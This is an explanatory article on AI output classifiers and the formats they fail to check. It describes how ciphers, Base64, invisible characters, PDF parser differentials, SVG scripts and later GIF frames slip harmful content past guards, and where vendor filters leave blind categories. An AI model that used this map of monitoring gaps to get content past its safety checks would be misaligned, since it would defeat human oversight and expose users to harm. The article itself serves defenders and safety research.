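# Output classifiers that cover only some formats of AI-generated artifacts

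## What an output classifier reads and what the user receives

An output classifier is a model or program, separate from the AI system that generates content, that judges the system's output before or while the user receives it. Chatbots and image generators are usually trained to refuse harmful requests, but that training sometimes fails, so companies add a classifier to catch the harmful output. If the classifier flags something, the company can withhold it or cut it short.

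When chatbots returned only text, the classifier read much the same thing the user received. That may no longer be true, because one assistant may now return a paragraph, a picture, a spoken reply, a Python script or a whole web page. Each of these is an artifact, meaning anything an AI system produces and delivers. People make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026).

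### From the model to the user

An artifact goes through five steps on its way to a person.

1. The model generates something. A language model writes tokens, which are word fragments, one after another. Image generators differ among themselves. OpenAI's older DALL·E was a diffusion model, which starts from noise and refines the whole picture over many passes, while the generator that OpenAI (2025) built into GPT-4o is autoregressive, meaning that it produces a picture piece by piece, much as a language model produces a sentence.
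2. Software stores the result in a format, which is a way of encoding it as data. The same picture could become a PNG file or a JPEG file. It may then get a further wrapping for the journey: OpenAI's *Images* reference for developers gives Base64 as the default for its GPT image models, an encoding that writes any data as ordinary letters, digits and a few symbols. A picture can therefore travel as what looks like a long string of nonsense text.
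3. The system passes some part of this to the classifier. It might be the whole file, or only the words in it, or a shrunken copy of the picture.
4. A renderer opens the file. A renderer is the program that turns the data into what the user sees, hears or runs, such as a browser, an audio player or the Python interpreter.
5. A person sees, hears or runs the result.

The steps can overlap. With a chatbot that displays its reply as it writes, all five are going on at once.

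Step three deserves the most attention because the classifier judges only what the system passes to it. Suppose an assistant answers a request with a friendly sentence and an attached slide deck, but the company's engineers have connected the classifier only to the chat text. The classifier correctly labels the sentence "clean", but the deck goes unchecked. The company's logs will show the same "clean" result as if the classifier had checked both and found no problem.

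### Recall and false positives

Two rates describe how well a classifier does on the artifacts it reads. Recall is the share of harmful artifacts it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless ones it flags. Suppose a classifier reads a hundred artifacts, ten of them harmful, and flags eight of the harmful ones and nine of the ninety harmless ones. Its recall is 8/10, or 80%, and its false positive rate is 9/90, or 10%. Neither rate is enough on its own, since a program that flags everything has perfect recall.

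If six of the ten harmful items were chat replies and four were drawings, and the classifier caught all six replies but only two of the drawings, recall would still be 80% overall. But it would be 100% for replies and 50% for drawings, a difference that the overall figure doesn't show.

### Scoring text while it streams

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes two text classifiers designed to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its safety training should prevent. One classifier checks the user's request and the other checks the model's reply. Their training examples are based on a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model writes examples from that list, and the researchers create more by translating them, paraphrasing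 them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.

The output classifier is a language model with a small extra layer that produces a score. After every token, it estimates the probability that the complete reply, including the part not yet written, will be harmful. After the first T′ of T tokens, this estimate is p(y = 1 | t₁, …, t_T′), where y = 1 means that the complete reply is harmful. When the score passes a threshold, the system stops the stream.

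During training, the classifier is penalized at every token where its estimate differs from the label of the whole reply. One high score is enough to end a live reply, and the system cannot undo that decision. The researchers therefore shifted gradually, over the first three quarters of training, from using the score at the current token to using the highest score so far. A version that answered the question "is this harmful?" in words was more accurate in their tests, but they chose the score-per-token design because it was simpler to run on a live stream.

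When a reply is streamed, the user has already read everything before the point where the classifier's score crosses the threshold. Sharma and colleagues measured the effect of this in 10,000 outputs from jailbreak attempts. They took the replies that only the output classifier had blocked, cut each one at the token where the block would have come, and had a language model grade the remaining text. In 117 cases, or 1.17% of all the attempts, that text was already harmful. In an earlier test, a programming error had caused a similar problem by letting users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply.

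*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's plain-language account, reports that the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts fell from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals on ordinary Claude traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and the cost of computation rose by 23.7%. These figures cover the input classifier, the output classifier and the model's own refusals together. In a separate comparison, using prompts from people Anthropic had paid to attack an earlier version, about 14% of attacks succeeded against the model alone, 2% with the input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. Most of the reduction there came from the input classifier, which acts before the model produces any output.

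The false positive rate also depends heavily on what people ask about. For the same low-refusal system, it was 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad academic test, and 26.05% on those from GPQA, a much harder one. The earlier prototype refused far more ordinary traffic, about 44% on Claude.ai. Anthropic trained the low-refusal version to recognise only information about chemical weapons, so it would let through a plan for a bank robbery, as intended.

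In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version of the system. Of 339 participants, four got answers to all eight forbidden questions, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that worked on all eight. The most successful approaches Anthropic listed included ciphers and encodings that got replies past the output classifier. Sharma and colleagues had anticipated this kind of attack and trained the *input* classifier to block requests for coded replies, because some of these replies make no sense without the request that set up the code. The later system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) judges each reply together with its request.

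### Checking a finished picture

OpenAI checks pictures under less time pressure, because it examines the complete picture before the user sees anything. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, the document on capabilities and safety tests published with the model on 8 September 2026, describes the process. A language model first reads the written request and refuses it if it breaks the rules. Otherwise, a monitor that can read both text and images checks everything going into the generator, including any photograph the user wants to edit. The same monitor then examines the finished picture.

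OpenAI tested all of this together on prompts it had written to produce forbidden pictures. With Sunburst, one of the two models in the release, 77.0% of the prompts led to a harmless picture, 21.9% ended in a block, and 1.09% would have shown the user a forbidden picture. The last figure was 1.41% for the other model, Flare, and 1.64% for the previous generation, Images 2.0. The differences from Images 2.0 were not statistically significant. Ordinary users do not write prompts like these, so the rates do not measure how often ChatGPT's pictures are harmful in normal use.

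The breakdown by subject is more interesting than the total. For Sunburst:

| Kind of prompt | Harmless picture | Blocked | Forbidden picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |
| All categories | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |

The generator rarely produced something harmless in response to sexual prompts, so preventing harmful output depended almost entirely on the blocks. Fewer than one in a hundred of the prompts that didn't yield something harmless got through them. For wrongdoing, the generator usually produced something harmless, but when it didn't, more than one in five prompts got through. The exact ratio deserves little weight because the categories vary in size and OpenAI warns that its automatic labels contain errors, but a gap that wide is hard to explain by noise alone.

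These figures do not give the recall of the picture check, since a "block" may have happened before there was any picture. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) is more useful for this. OpenAI generated 3,112 pictures from hostile prompts, and an automated grader, using the consensus of ten judgements, found that 685 of them broke the rules. The picture check flagged 598 of the 685, a recall of 87.3%. The check on the written prompt flagged 529, including 60 that the picture check had missed, evidently because the prompt contained information that the picture did not. Together, the two checks caught 658, or 96.1%.

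Recall was lower in "thinking mode", where the model reasons and searches the web before it draws. There the picture check caught 357 of 464 forbidden pictures (76.9%), and the two checks together caught 406 (87.5%). Users were still about equally well protected, because the model produced a forbidden picture only 6.7% of the time in this mode, compared with 22.0% otherwise. Perhaps the forbidden pictures it still produces are harder to recognise.

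Neither card gives a false positive rate for the picture check, so it is unclear how many harmless pictures it withholds. The rates also depend on the test: Images 2.0 let through 27 of 3,112 pictures (0.9%) in the test reported in its own card, but 1.64% in the test reported in its successor's card. The 2.5 rates should not be assumed to hold for Images 2.6, which came out in November 2026 and has a separate system card listed in OpenAI's *Deployment safety* index.

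### Modality and format

Modality, the kind of signal a person perceives (text, image, audio or video), is too coarse a category for describing what these systems cover, because one modality has many formats. Anthropic's classifier covers text, and OpenAI's monitor covers text and images. But an image can be stored as a PNG file, which holds a grid of coloured dots, or as an SVG file, which holds text instructions for drawing it. The two can look identical on a screen, yet a classifier that takes a grid of dots as input cannot process the SVG until another program has drawn it.

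Animated GIFs raise a smaller version of the same difficulty. According to Mediasat, Images 2.6 makes a GIF by generating a sheet of successive frames that then play in a loop. A classifier could check the whole sheet or only the opening frame, and an engineer could fairly call either an image check. OpenAI's card for Images 2.5 describes a check of the "final output image", but it predates the GIFs and does not mention frames.

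A model can also put information in an image instead of in text. To measure how much dangerous knowledge Images 2.5 had, OpenAI told the model to write its working and final answer inside a picture, then graded the answer. The user can read words in a picture, but a classifier that takes only text never receives them. In testing Images 2.0, a bioweapons expert judged a few of its pictures accurate enough that they might help a novice, and OpenAI responded by writing a version of its biological safety policy specifically for images.

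### One file, three readings

OpenAI's *Image generation* guide lists SVG among the formats that its newest image models can return, and language models can write SVG directly, as they write any other code. Here is a small, harmless file of that kind, with a circle, a caption and a script:

```svg
<svg xmlns="http://www.w3.org/2000/svg" viewBox="0 0 200 120">
  <circle cx="100" cy="50" r="30" fill="green"/>
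  <text x="100" y="105" text-anchor="middle">Tap the circle</text>
  <script>
    const c = document.querySelector("circle");
    c.addEventListener("click", () => c.setAttribute("fill", "red"));
  </script>
</svg>
```

Someone who opens it in a browser sees a green circle above the words "Tap the circle". A tap turns the circle red. (Whether the script runs at all depends on how the renderer loads the file.)

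A text classifier that receives the whole file gets every character above, including the caption and the script in plain text. It gets the drawing only as numbers, and would have to work out from them what the picture looks like. That is easy for one circle and much harder for a face made of several thousand curves. If engineers strip out the markup first, to save money or avoid classifier errors, the classifier receives only three words.

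An image classifier can't process the file until another program renders it as an image. The image shows a green disc with a caption underneath, and the classifier can read the caption if it recognizes text well. The file's script doesn't appear in the image.

A code scanner searches source code for dangerous operations, such as sending data to another computer. It finds two lines of script that change a colour and does not flag them. It would not flag the caption either, whatever the caption said, because a caption is not an operation.

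All three verdicts are clean, and all three are correct. Yet after tapping, the user sees a red circle, which no classifier examined. The text classifier and the scanner received the instruction but not its effect, and the picture classifier received the drawing as it was before the tap. This doesn't matter here because the file can do nothing worse than change a colour. It might matter in a more complex file made from a stranger's prompt, where clean verdicts on the instruction and the initial drawing may not mean that the artifact is clean.

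## Four ways harmful content gets missed

Suppose a publisher runs a book-club assistant that must not give away the endings of detective novels. An output classifier checks what the assistant produces for spoilers, which stand in here for harmful content. One evening a reader finds out anyway that the gardener did it. This could have happened in four ways:

1. The spoiler never reached the classifier.
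2. The spoiler was in a file that the classifier's software and the reader's software interpreted differently.
3. The classifier received the spoiler in a form whose meaning it could not recover.
4. The classifier recovered the meaning and still returned "safe".

The publisher needs to know which it was, because the repairs differ. More training won't help a classifier that never received the file.

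### The content never reaches the classifier

The classifier might not check a recording of the last chapter that the assistant attaches, just as it didn't check the slide deck in the earlier example. Or the publisher's engineers might send the classifier a presentation's slides but not its speaker notes. Partial checking is often deliberate because it saves time and money, and antivirus programs do it too. *Abusing File Processing in Malware Detectors for Fun and Profit* (Jana and Shmatikov, 2012) describes scanners that look only at the "interesting" parts of a file, such as the macros (small built-in programs) in a Word document. This works only as long as the other parts can't do harm.

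Some classifiers can't check outputs at all. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), a paper from a team at the Chinese company Ant Group, compares the team's own models with ten other guard models (safety classifiers for language models). Two of the ten, DeBERTa-PI-v2 and Llama Prompt Guard 2, check only the language model's input. A classifier may also accept a file but ignore its content. In an experiment described later, a text guard gave the same verdict on images whatever they showed. A blind cell is a combination of harm category and format for which the verdict does not depend on the content.

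Engineers can fix this by listing every artifact the assistant can deliver and tracing which parts of each one the classifier receives. They can then send the classifier the missing parts, or fail closed by withholding whatever it cannot check. Software does not always fail closed by default. Several of the scanners that Jana and Shmatikov tested reported a certain kind of help file as clean when the scanners could not unpack it.

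Antivirus engineers can test their set-up with EICAR, a harmless file that scanners flag by convention. The publisher could similarly make up a sentence that the classifier always flags and plant it in captions, speaker notes, recordings and other parts of an artifact. If the classifier misses the sentence in one of these places, it probably isn't receiving that part.

### The classifier and the renderer disagree about the file

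Before a program can use a file it has to parse it, which means working out from the raw bytes where the text is, which numbers are colours, and so on. A parser differential is a case in which the checker and the renderer interpret the same bytes differently. Suppose the assistant makes a PDF with two columns:

```
The butler            The gardener
slept all night.      poisoned the soup.
```

A person reads down each column, but some programs that extract text from PDFs read straight across the page. They would give the classifier "The butler The gardener slept all night. poisoned the soup." That text doesn't make clear who poisoned the soup, so the classifier might reasonably pass it, but a person reading the PDF would still learn the ending.

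That file is an accident, but people can also cause parser differentials on purpose to evade malware scanners. A scanner first guesses a file's type and then parses it as that type, and the user's computer may do either step differently. Jana and Shmatikov took files infected with five simple, well-known viruses and changed only the files' metadata, leaving the viruses intact. They counted an exploit as successful if a scanner flagged the original file but not the altered one, and an ordinary application could still open or run the altered file. They found 45 such exploits, and all 36 scanners they tested were vulnerable at both steps.

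To fix this, a better parser would need to interpret files the same way as every program that might open them. Each application opens some files that break the format's specification, and interprets them in its own way. A scanner protecting several applications must therefore follow the specification on valid files and reproduce each application's behavior, including its bugs, on the invalid files that application opens. Rejecting every invalid file would cause too many false positives. Jana and Shmatikov cite a finding that up to 68% of Windows programs in circulation had structural anomalies. Matching another program's behavior is hard even for developers who are trying to make the two compatible. Of 743 compatibility bugs between OpenOffice and Microsoft Office, 238 came from file processing.

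Jana and Shmatikov thought it more promising to use only one parser. The checker and the application can share it, or the application can parse the file with restricted permissions and pass the result to the checker before doing anything else with it. A company could also open each file in a virtual copy of the user's computer, but the copy would need the same versions of the same programs.

An AI company is in a better position than an antivirus company because its own software usually writes the file. It can limit the assistant to a simple, strictly valid version of each format and reject anything else, with less risk of blocking harmless files that are slightly malformed. If the artifact appears inside the company's own app, the company also controls the renderer and can check its output. It loses that control when the user opens the downloaded file in another program.

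PDFs remain a problem because different programs can disagree about how to display a PDF or extract its text, as shown in earlier work cited by *CrackedPDFs* (2026). *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) examines PDFs used as chatbot inputs. When the visible page differs from the extracted text, the chatbot may receive text that the user cannot see. Filters for hidden text removed some of it but did not compare what remained with the visible page. If a platform instead converts each page to an image and reads the text from the image, text that only an extractor can find never reaches the model.

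With outputs, the reverse is more worrying, when the user sees something the extractor missed. Checking an image of the page also helps here, but the image doesn't capture scripts or anything else that acts only after the file opens.

### The classifier cannot recover the meaning

Now suppose the assistant returns a Python script that draws the gardener tipping a green bottle into the soup. The classifier receives every line of it. But it learned from prose, and the script contains only coordinates and colours, so it has no way to get from those to the murder. (A classifier that had learned from enough drawing scripts might manage it.)

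*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed that some jailbreaks work because safety training generalises less widely than a model's capabilities do, a failure it called mismatched generalisation. *aiXamine* (2026), a set of tests for language models, including frontier models, found similar unevenness and describes safety generalisation as "highly fragmented". It reports a gap of 47 points within its jailbreak tests, compared with 13.6 points within its tests of robustness to unfamiliar inputs.

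In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) trained AI agents to imitate either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety. The two teachers were about equally easy to imitate on the training tasks, but the safe teacher was considerably harder to imitate on new tasks, both for an agent flying a simulated quadcopter and for a language model doing customer-relations work. The researchers also proved a related result for a standard family of control problems. If K(Q) is the best controller for task Q, the largest value of ‖K(Q₁) − K(Q₂)‖ / ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖ measures how sharply the right behaviour changes between tasks. This value is in many cases higher with safety requirements than without them, and sharper changes are harder to learn from examples.

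These studies tested the models that act or answer, across different tasks or types of risk. Their results make it more plausible that a classifier trained on chat replies would do badly on scripts, but the studies didn't measure this.

The company can fix this by training the classifier on the missing form or by converting the content to a form that the classifier already handles. *DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) does both for prompts. It adds a step that detects and undoes encodings before a guard model, Llama Guard, receives the text, and it trains the guard further. The training alone raised the share of jailbreak prompts that the guard stopped from 57.65% to 91.67%. But that training was mainly for prompts built from familiar jailbreak templates, so the figures do not show how much the decoding step helps with encoded prompts.

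Neither repair can be complete if the classifier is much weaker than the generator. *Unread or Unenforced?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Fairoze and colleagues that no filter running substantially faster than the model it protects can separate all hostile prompts from harmless ones. The proof is about prompts, but output classifiers are also often kept small and fast to reduce costs.

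### The classifier recovers the meaning and returns "safe"

A text classifier may pass harmful content that opens like a refusal, because most refusals are safe. For example, it may pass "I won't spoil the ending, but the gardener poisoned the soup", even though this is plain English that it should be able to follow. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, found this weakness in safety guards from several model families, with smaller models generally more vulnerable. They reduced it by suppressing a small number of components inside the guards. The guards remained about as good at detecting harm and could still recognise real refusals, which suggests that the shortcut is at least partly separate from these abilities.

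The surrounding context can also change an output guard's verdict. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) studied systems that look up documents and add them to the user's request. It tested output guards on the same replies with and without those documents. Some verdicts flipped, at a rate that depended on both the guard and the model that wrote the reply. Since the reply was identical in both settings, its format probably doesn't explain the flips.

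One fix is to train the classifier on better-labelled examples. *SingGuard-NSFA* uses language models to label its training data and instructs them to judge code and commands by what they do, whether or not anyone has run them. A note saying "for research purposes only" does not change the label. An explanation of how an attack works, or how to defend against it, counts as safe unless it amounts to instructions for carrying out the attack. The training set also pairs each risky example with a similar-looking harmless one. For example, it pairs ransomware with a program that encrypts a single file and stores the key securely, so the classifier can't tell them apart by the word "encrypt" alone.

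In the team's own test, the finished models caught about 99% of risky replies, and about 97% of the replies they flagged were risky. These results are encouraging, but the test replies came from much the same process as the training data, and the team's test on material from other sources included only prompts. The team didn't train a version without the labelling rule, so nobody knows how much the rule contributed.

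A classifier for code needs to check the words as well as the function, or it would miss some harmful artifacts. *Think Before You Code* (2026) explains that harmful language in generated code can appear in comments, variable names, or text that the program stores. For example, a script that adds up a restaurant bill could be harmless in function but contain a comment naming the murderer. *SingGuard-NSFA* deliberately leaves offensive and violent text to other classifiers.

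Another repair is to replace the part of the guard that turns its internal activity into a verdict. The Ant Group team took Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, left its weights unchanged, and trained small new classifiers on its internal activity. Llama Guard 3 had started with a recall of 77.1% on replies, and the new classifiers moved it above all the other outside guards on each of the team's three tests. Its internal activity evidently already contained much of the information needed. Some of its original misses were not errors by its own rules, because Meta had not designed it for these particular risks. *LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gain from SIREN, a detector that combines signals from many internal layers of a language model. SIREN beat leading open guards with 250 times fewer trained parameters.

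### Testing whether a guard had read what it missed

From outside, a guard that cannot recover the meaning and a guard that recovers it but doesn't act on it look the same, since both return "safe". Zhang and colleagues tried to tell them apart by examining the guards' internal activity. They tested Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, two open guards from 2024, and only on prompts. The test went as follows:

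1. They gave each guard 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics, all in plain English. They recorded its residual stream, the numbers that a language model passes from layer to layer as it processes text.
2. They trained an activation probe to tell harmful from harmless requests using those numbers. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity; here the model was the guard itself.
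3. They encoded the same requests in 19 ways and applied the probe again without retraining it. The encodings were twelve ciphers and character codes, such as Morse, two reorderings of the text, and five surface changes, such as lookalike letters or invisible characters.
4. From the same run, they took the guard's own verdict by comparing its scores for "safe" and "unsafe".

If the probe still separates harmful from harmless requests after encoding, the guard's internal activity probably carries some of their meaning. A retrained probe would be weaker evidence, because it could pick up any difference between the two encoded sets. The researchers measured the separation by AUROC, the chance that a random harmful request gets a higher probe score than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

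The trouble is that a probe may react to something other than meaning. The harmful requests averaged 86 characters and the harmless ones 74, for example, and a longer request usually stays longer after encoding. Zhang and colleagues added a series of controls, and most of their apparent results disappeared:

| Controls applied so far | Encodings left, Llama Guard 3 | Encodings left, WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
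| Probe beats randomly shuffled labels | 17 | 12 |
| Labels shuffled only among requests of similar length | 6 | 7 |
| Probe also beats its scores on undecodable encodings | 4 | 4 |
| Probe tested on requests it had not trained on | 3 | 4 |
| Guard blocks more than it does for harmless text in the same wrapper | 3 | 3 |

The third control uses encodings that the guard's base model, the general language model it was built from, never decoded when asked to. If the guard can't decode them either, the probe's scores on them must come from surface features. This control removed the most striking result in the first analysis, where Llama Guard 3 had seemed to decode 77% of the harmful requests written in one cipher but blocked none of them.

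The fourth control tests for memorisation. The encoded requests were versions of the ones the probe had trained on, so it could score well by memorising individual requests. When the researchers trained it on half the requests and tested it on the other half, the highest AUROC fell from 0.985 to 0.845.

The last control tested whether a guard might block an encoded request only because of the accompanying sentence, which said that the request was encoded. The researchers put the same sentence before plain, harmless requests. With one encoding, WildGuard blocked 44 of 100 of these but only 25 of 100 encoded harmful requests, so its blocks with that encoding are little evidence of whether it understood the requests.

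Three encodings survived for each guard. One of them reorders the words but leaves each word readable, and the researchers treated it as a comparison case. For lookalike letters, the estimates of requests read but not blocked were 3 and 4 in 100, with ranges that included zero. Only invisible characters gave a result that stayed above zero for both guards:

| Invisible characters, per 100 harmful requests | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
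|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 83 | 71 |
| Read but not blocked (range over 200 random splits) | 8 (2–16) | 7 (2–14) |

Zhang and colleagues treat the 8 and 7 as lower bounds, because a probe tested on new requests tends to miss some that the guard did read. But these figures could also be too high. The researchers counted a request as "read" if its probe score was higher than the scores of three-quarters of the harmless requests, so a quarter of the harmless requests also pass. WildGuard failed to block 29 harmful requests. If the probe could not distinguish these from harmless ones, about seven would still count as read, which matches the study's result. For Llama Guard 3, the same calculation gives about four, against the eight observed. The AUROC does not settle this, because it covers all 100 harmful requests, including those the guards blocked. The evidence that WildGuard read the requests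 it missed is therefore weak, and the evidence for Llama Guard 3 is only somewhat better.

The study also doesn't show that either guard's verdict could have used the information the probe found. The researchers say the next step is to remove that information and see whether the verdict changes. They draw no conclusion about whether the guard reads the ciphers, since a simple probe might miss a meaning that the guard stores in a more complicated way.

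They also tested whether the guards were blocking anything that looked encoded without reading it. They found little sign of this, with at most 1 such request in 100 for the surviving encodings. But that count came from a lenient threshold and a probe that had already seen the requests. At the stricter threshold, testing on unseen requests raised the count from at most 4 to between 7 and 26.

The same method should work on outputs. A company could train a probe on its classifier's internal activity for plain-text replies, then apply it to the same content written as a script or a web page, with the same controls. Outsiders usually could not do this, because they see only a commercial classifier's verdicts. The percentages should not be assumed to hold for outputs, because the researchers left WildGuard's reply field empty, even though it can judge replies as well as requests. In the Ant Group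 tests, Llama Guard 3 caught 77.1% of risky replies but only 52.5% of risky prompts, which suggests that a guard's performance on prompts does not reliably predict its performance on replies.

The plain block rates are more directly useful because an engineer can respond to them without knowing whether a guard failed to read a request or failed to act on it. Neither guard blocked any of the 100 harmful requests in Base64, the encoding in which OpenAI's API returns images by default. An image in Base64 would be even harder for a text classifier to read than an encoded sentence. An engineer who finds such data on its way to the classifier can decode it first.

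## What deployed classifiers say they cover

OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer classifiers that other companies can attach to their AI products. Each publishes developer documentation that lists the harms its classifier looks for and the files it accepts.

Companies' pages about their classifiers are better evidence of what the classifiers don't cover than of how well they work. If a company writes that its classifier doesn't handle audio, that is probably true, since admitting it doesn't help sell the product. A claim to detect harmful code is harder to interpret, because the classifier might catch most harmful code or very little of it. The pages also change often, so the dates below show when each page matched the description given here.

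### OpenAI's moderation endpoint

OpenAI gives developers free use of a classifier named omni-moderation, which returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories of harm. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide divides the categories as follows (August 2026, and unchanged in November):

| What omni-moderation checks | Categories |
|---|---|
| Text and images | Sexual content; violence; graphic violence; self-harm; intent to self-harm; instructions for self-harm |
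| Text only | Harassment; threatening harassment; hate; threatening hate; advice on illegal acts; advice on illegal acts involving violence or weapons; sexual content involving minors |

OpenAI partly fills the gap in the last text-only category with a separate image classifier for child abuse material, which is open to approved organisations. The gap for illegal acts is harder to excuse, because image generators can now write a whole page of instructions inside a picture. OpenAI's example of that category is the phrase "how to shoplift". If a developer sends omni-moderation a shoplifting guide as a picture, it doesn't check for this category, though it would check the same words sent as text.

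According to OpenAI's *omni-moderation* page (May 2026), the classifier accepts images of up to 20 MB and does not support audio or video. The only dated version of the model on that page is from September 2024, before OpenAI built an image generator into GPT-4o. Its age is a reason to test it on newer images, though it may still work well on them.

Developers can also request moderation scores along with a generated reply. These scores cover the arguments the model sends to tools, such as a search engine, and the results the tools return, if they appear in the conversation (OpenAI, November 2026). The scores don't cover tool names, tool descriptions or schemas, which specify the format of a tool's input or the model's reply. Developers usually write these themselves, so the omission rarely matters, but it could in a product that builds its tools from text supplied by strangers.

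Timing is a bigger limitation. When the reply streams, the scores arrive only after the model has finished it, whereas Anthropic's output classifier produces a score at every token. An application that displays words as they arrive will therefore get the scores after it has shown the user the whole reply. To use the scores before the user sees anything, the developer has to hold the reply back until they arrive. The check can also fail and return an error message instead of scores. OpenAI's sample code stops the program when that happens, so an application that copies it will fail closed.

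### A zero with two meanings

OpenAI states that its classifier returns a score of 0 in the seven text-only categories when a developer sends an image with no text. A harmless image can also score 0, or very close to it, in the categories the classifier does check, so a score of 0 can mean either that the classifier found nothing harmful or that it did not check.

Suppose a company sells greeting cards that customers design with an image generator, and a customer makes one that cruelly mocks a classmate. The company's program sends the picture to omni-moderation, gets back "harassment: false" and prints the card. Lowering the harassment threshold wouldn't help, because the score isn't based on the picture.

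The error gets worse when the company adds up its results. At the end of the month, its safety team might find harassment in 2% of chat replies and 0% of cards, conclude that cards are its safest product, and move its human reviewers to the chat. But the classifier doesn't check images for any of the seven categories, so a chart of its results would show no violations in images even if there were some.

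OpenAI does give developers a way to tell the two meanings apart. Alongside the scores, the classifier returns a field named `category_applied_input_types`, which lists the kinds of input that each score applies to. The OpenAI guide illustrates this with a frame from a war film, sent without text. Some of the results were:

| Category | Score | Input types the score applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | 0.8599 | image |
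| Graphic violence | 0.3770 | image |
| Threatening harassment | 0.0022 | none |
| Harassment | 0.0012 | none |
| Self-harm | 0.0011 | image |
| Sexual content | 0.0000002 | image |

The scores for the two unchecked categories aren't exactly 0, although the same guide states that they should be. They are also slightly higher than the score for self-harm, which the classifier did check. A program that looked for an exact 0 would take both harassment scores for real results. Only the last column separates the categories reliably, and a developer can read it with a few lines of code:

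```python
applied = result["category_applied_input_types"]["harassment"]
if "image" not in applied:
    status = "not checked"
```

The program needs to check that the list contains "image", not just that it isn't empty. If the company sends the card's caption along with the picture, the harassment score should apply to the caption, so the list should contain "text" even though the classifier hasn't checked the drawing for harassment.

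### Amazon Bedrock

Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, rents out AI models through a service called Bedrock and sells filters for them called Bedrock Guardrails. The content filters cover hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct (such as crime and fraud) and prompt attacks. Prompt attacks are in what users send, so that category matters less for outputs.

AWS is unusual in making specific claims about how Guardrails covers code. In November 2025, it announced in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds support for coding use cases* that it had extended the filters to comments, variable and function names, and string literals (text stored in a program). This extension should catch artifacts like the restaurant-bill script with a murderer's name in a comment.

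AWS's *Code domain support* page (July 2026) claims broader coverage. It adds "programming logic and implementation details" to the list and says the filters apply to both inputs and outputs. But its example of harmful content is a request to complete a Python script whose description mentions films with nudity, so the filter could catch it from the words alone. None of the page's examples has innocent words and a harmful function, like the script that draws the gardener poisoning the soup. AWS's filters may well catch some scripts of that kind, but the examples don't show that they do.

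Code coverage also depends on which of two tiers the customer has chosen. AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* (November 2026) describes enhanced support for code in the Standard tier and lists "N/A" for the older Classic tier. Classic may still process a script as ordinary text, but AWS makes no promise about the result. Some customers have reason to stay on Classic because the Standard tier can process data in a different AWS Region, which a company's privacy rules may not allow. AWS also suggests Classic for customers who need time to migrate.

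For pictures, AWS's *Block harmful images with content filters* (July 2026) gives a limit of 4 MB and 8,000 by 8,000 pixels, and PNG and JPEG are the only accepted types. The filters can check pictures that a model generates as well as those that users upload. Several conditions are easy to overlook:

- Image checking is off until the customer turns it on.
- If a picture contains text, the filter evaluates only the first 100 words. A picture of a full printed page could easily contain 400.
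- Coverage varies by location. In Frankfurt, image checking includes misconduct. In London, where the feature is still in preview, it covers only hate, insults, sexual content and violence.
- AWS's sample configuration turns on image checking for those same four categories and leaves misconduct as text only. A developer in Frankfurt who copies it will create a blind cell that the service could have covered.

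According to AWS's *GuardrailImageBlock* reference, each image must be labelled with its type, and the only valid labels are "png" and "jpeg". A developer with a GIF or WebP file will therefore find out early that the guardrail doesn't accept it, and has to convert the file or knowingly leave it unchecked.

According to AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (May 2026), the filters also skip one part of a text reply, the "reasoning content blocks" in which some models work through a problem before answering. An application that displays these blocks shows users text that the filters have not checked.

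### Azure AI Content Safety

Microsoft's classifier covers fewer kinds of harm, but it covers the same ones in text and images. *What is Azure AI Content Safety?*, a Microsoft overview from about 2024, lists hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm for both. It also tells customers not to use the service to detect illegal images of child exploitation. The text check accepts up to 10,000 characters at a time, so a developer has to split longer text, possibly in the middle of a harmful passage.

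Microsoft's image check accepts more file types than Bedrock's. Microsoft's *Exercise* on image guardrails (May 2026) lists JPEG, PNG, GIF, BMP, TIFF and WebP, up to 4 MB and between 50 and 7,200 pixels on each side. The older overview gives a maximum of 2,048 pixels, so a developer who relies on it might shrink images unnecessarily and lose detail that the classifier could have used.

Azure accepts animated GIFs but checks only the first frame. A harmless image scores 0, but an animation with harmful later frames can also score 0 if it opens on a title card. In *How are animated GIFs handled by the Azure Content Safety API?*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, Matt C (2025) asked whether the service checked every frame, because the score didn't show it. A few days later, the same developer reported that, judging by some tests, it checked only the first.

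Whether a classifier covers animated GIFs matters more now that OpenAI's image model makes them. A developer can split an animation into frames and send each one to the classifier separately, but a 30-frame GIF would need 30 checks. Checking every fifth frame would take only six, but could miss something that appears briefly.

Microsoft also builds these classifiers into the AI models it sells through Azure. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* (undated), this built-in filtering covers image generators but not audio models such as Whisper, which turns speech into text. For agents, AI systems that take actions with tools, Microsoft (undated) offers preview versions of checks on what the agent sends to a tool and what the tool returns.

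### Google's Model Armor

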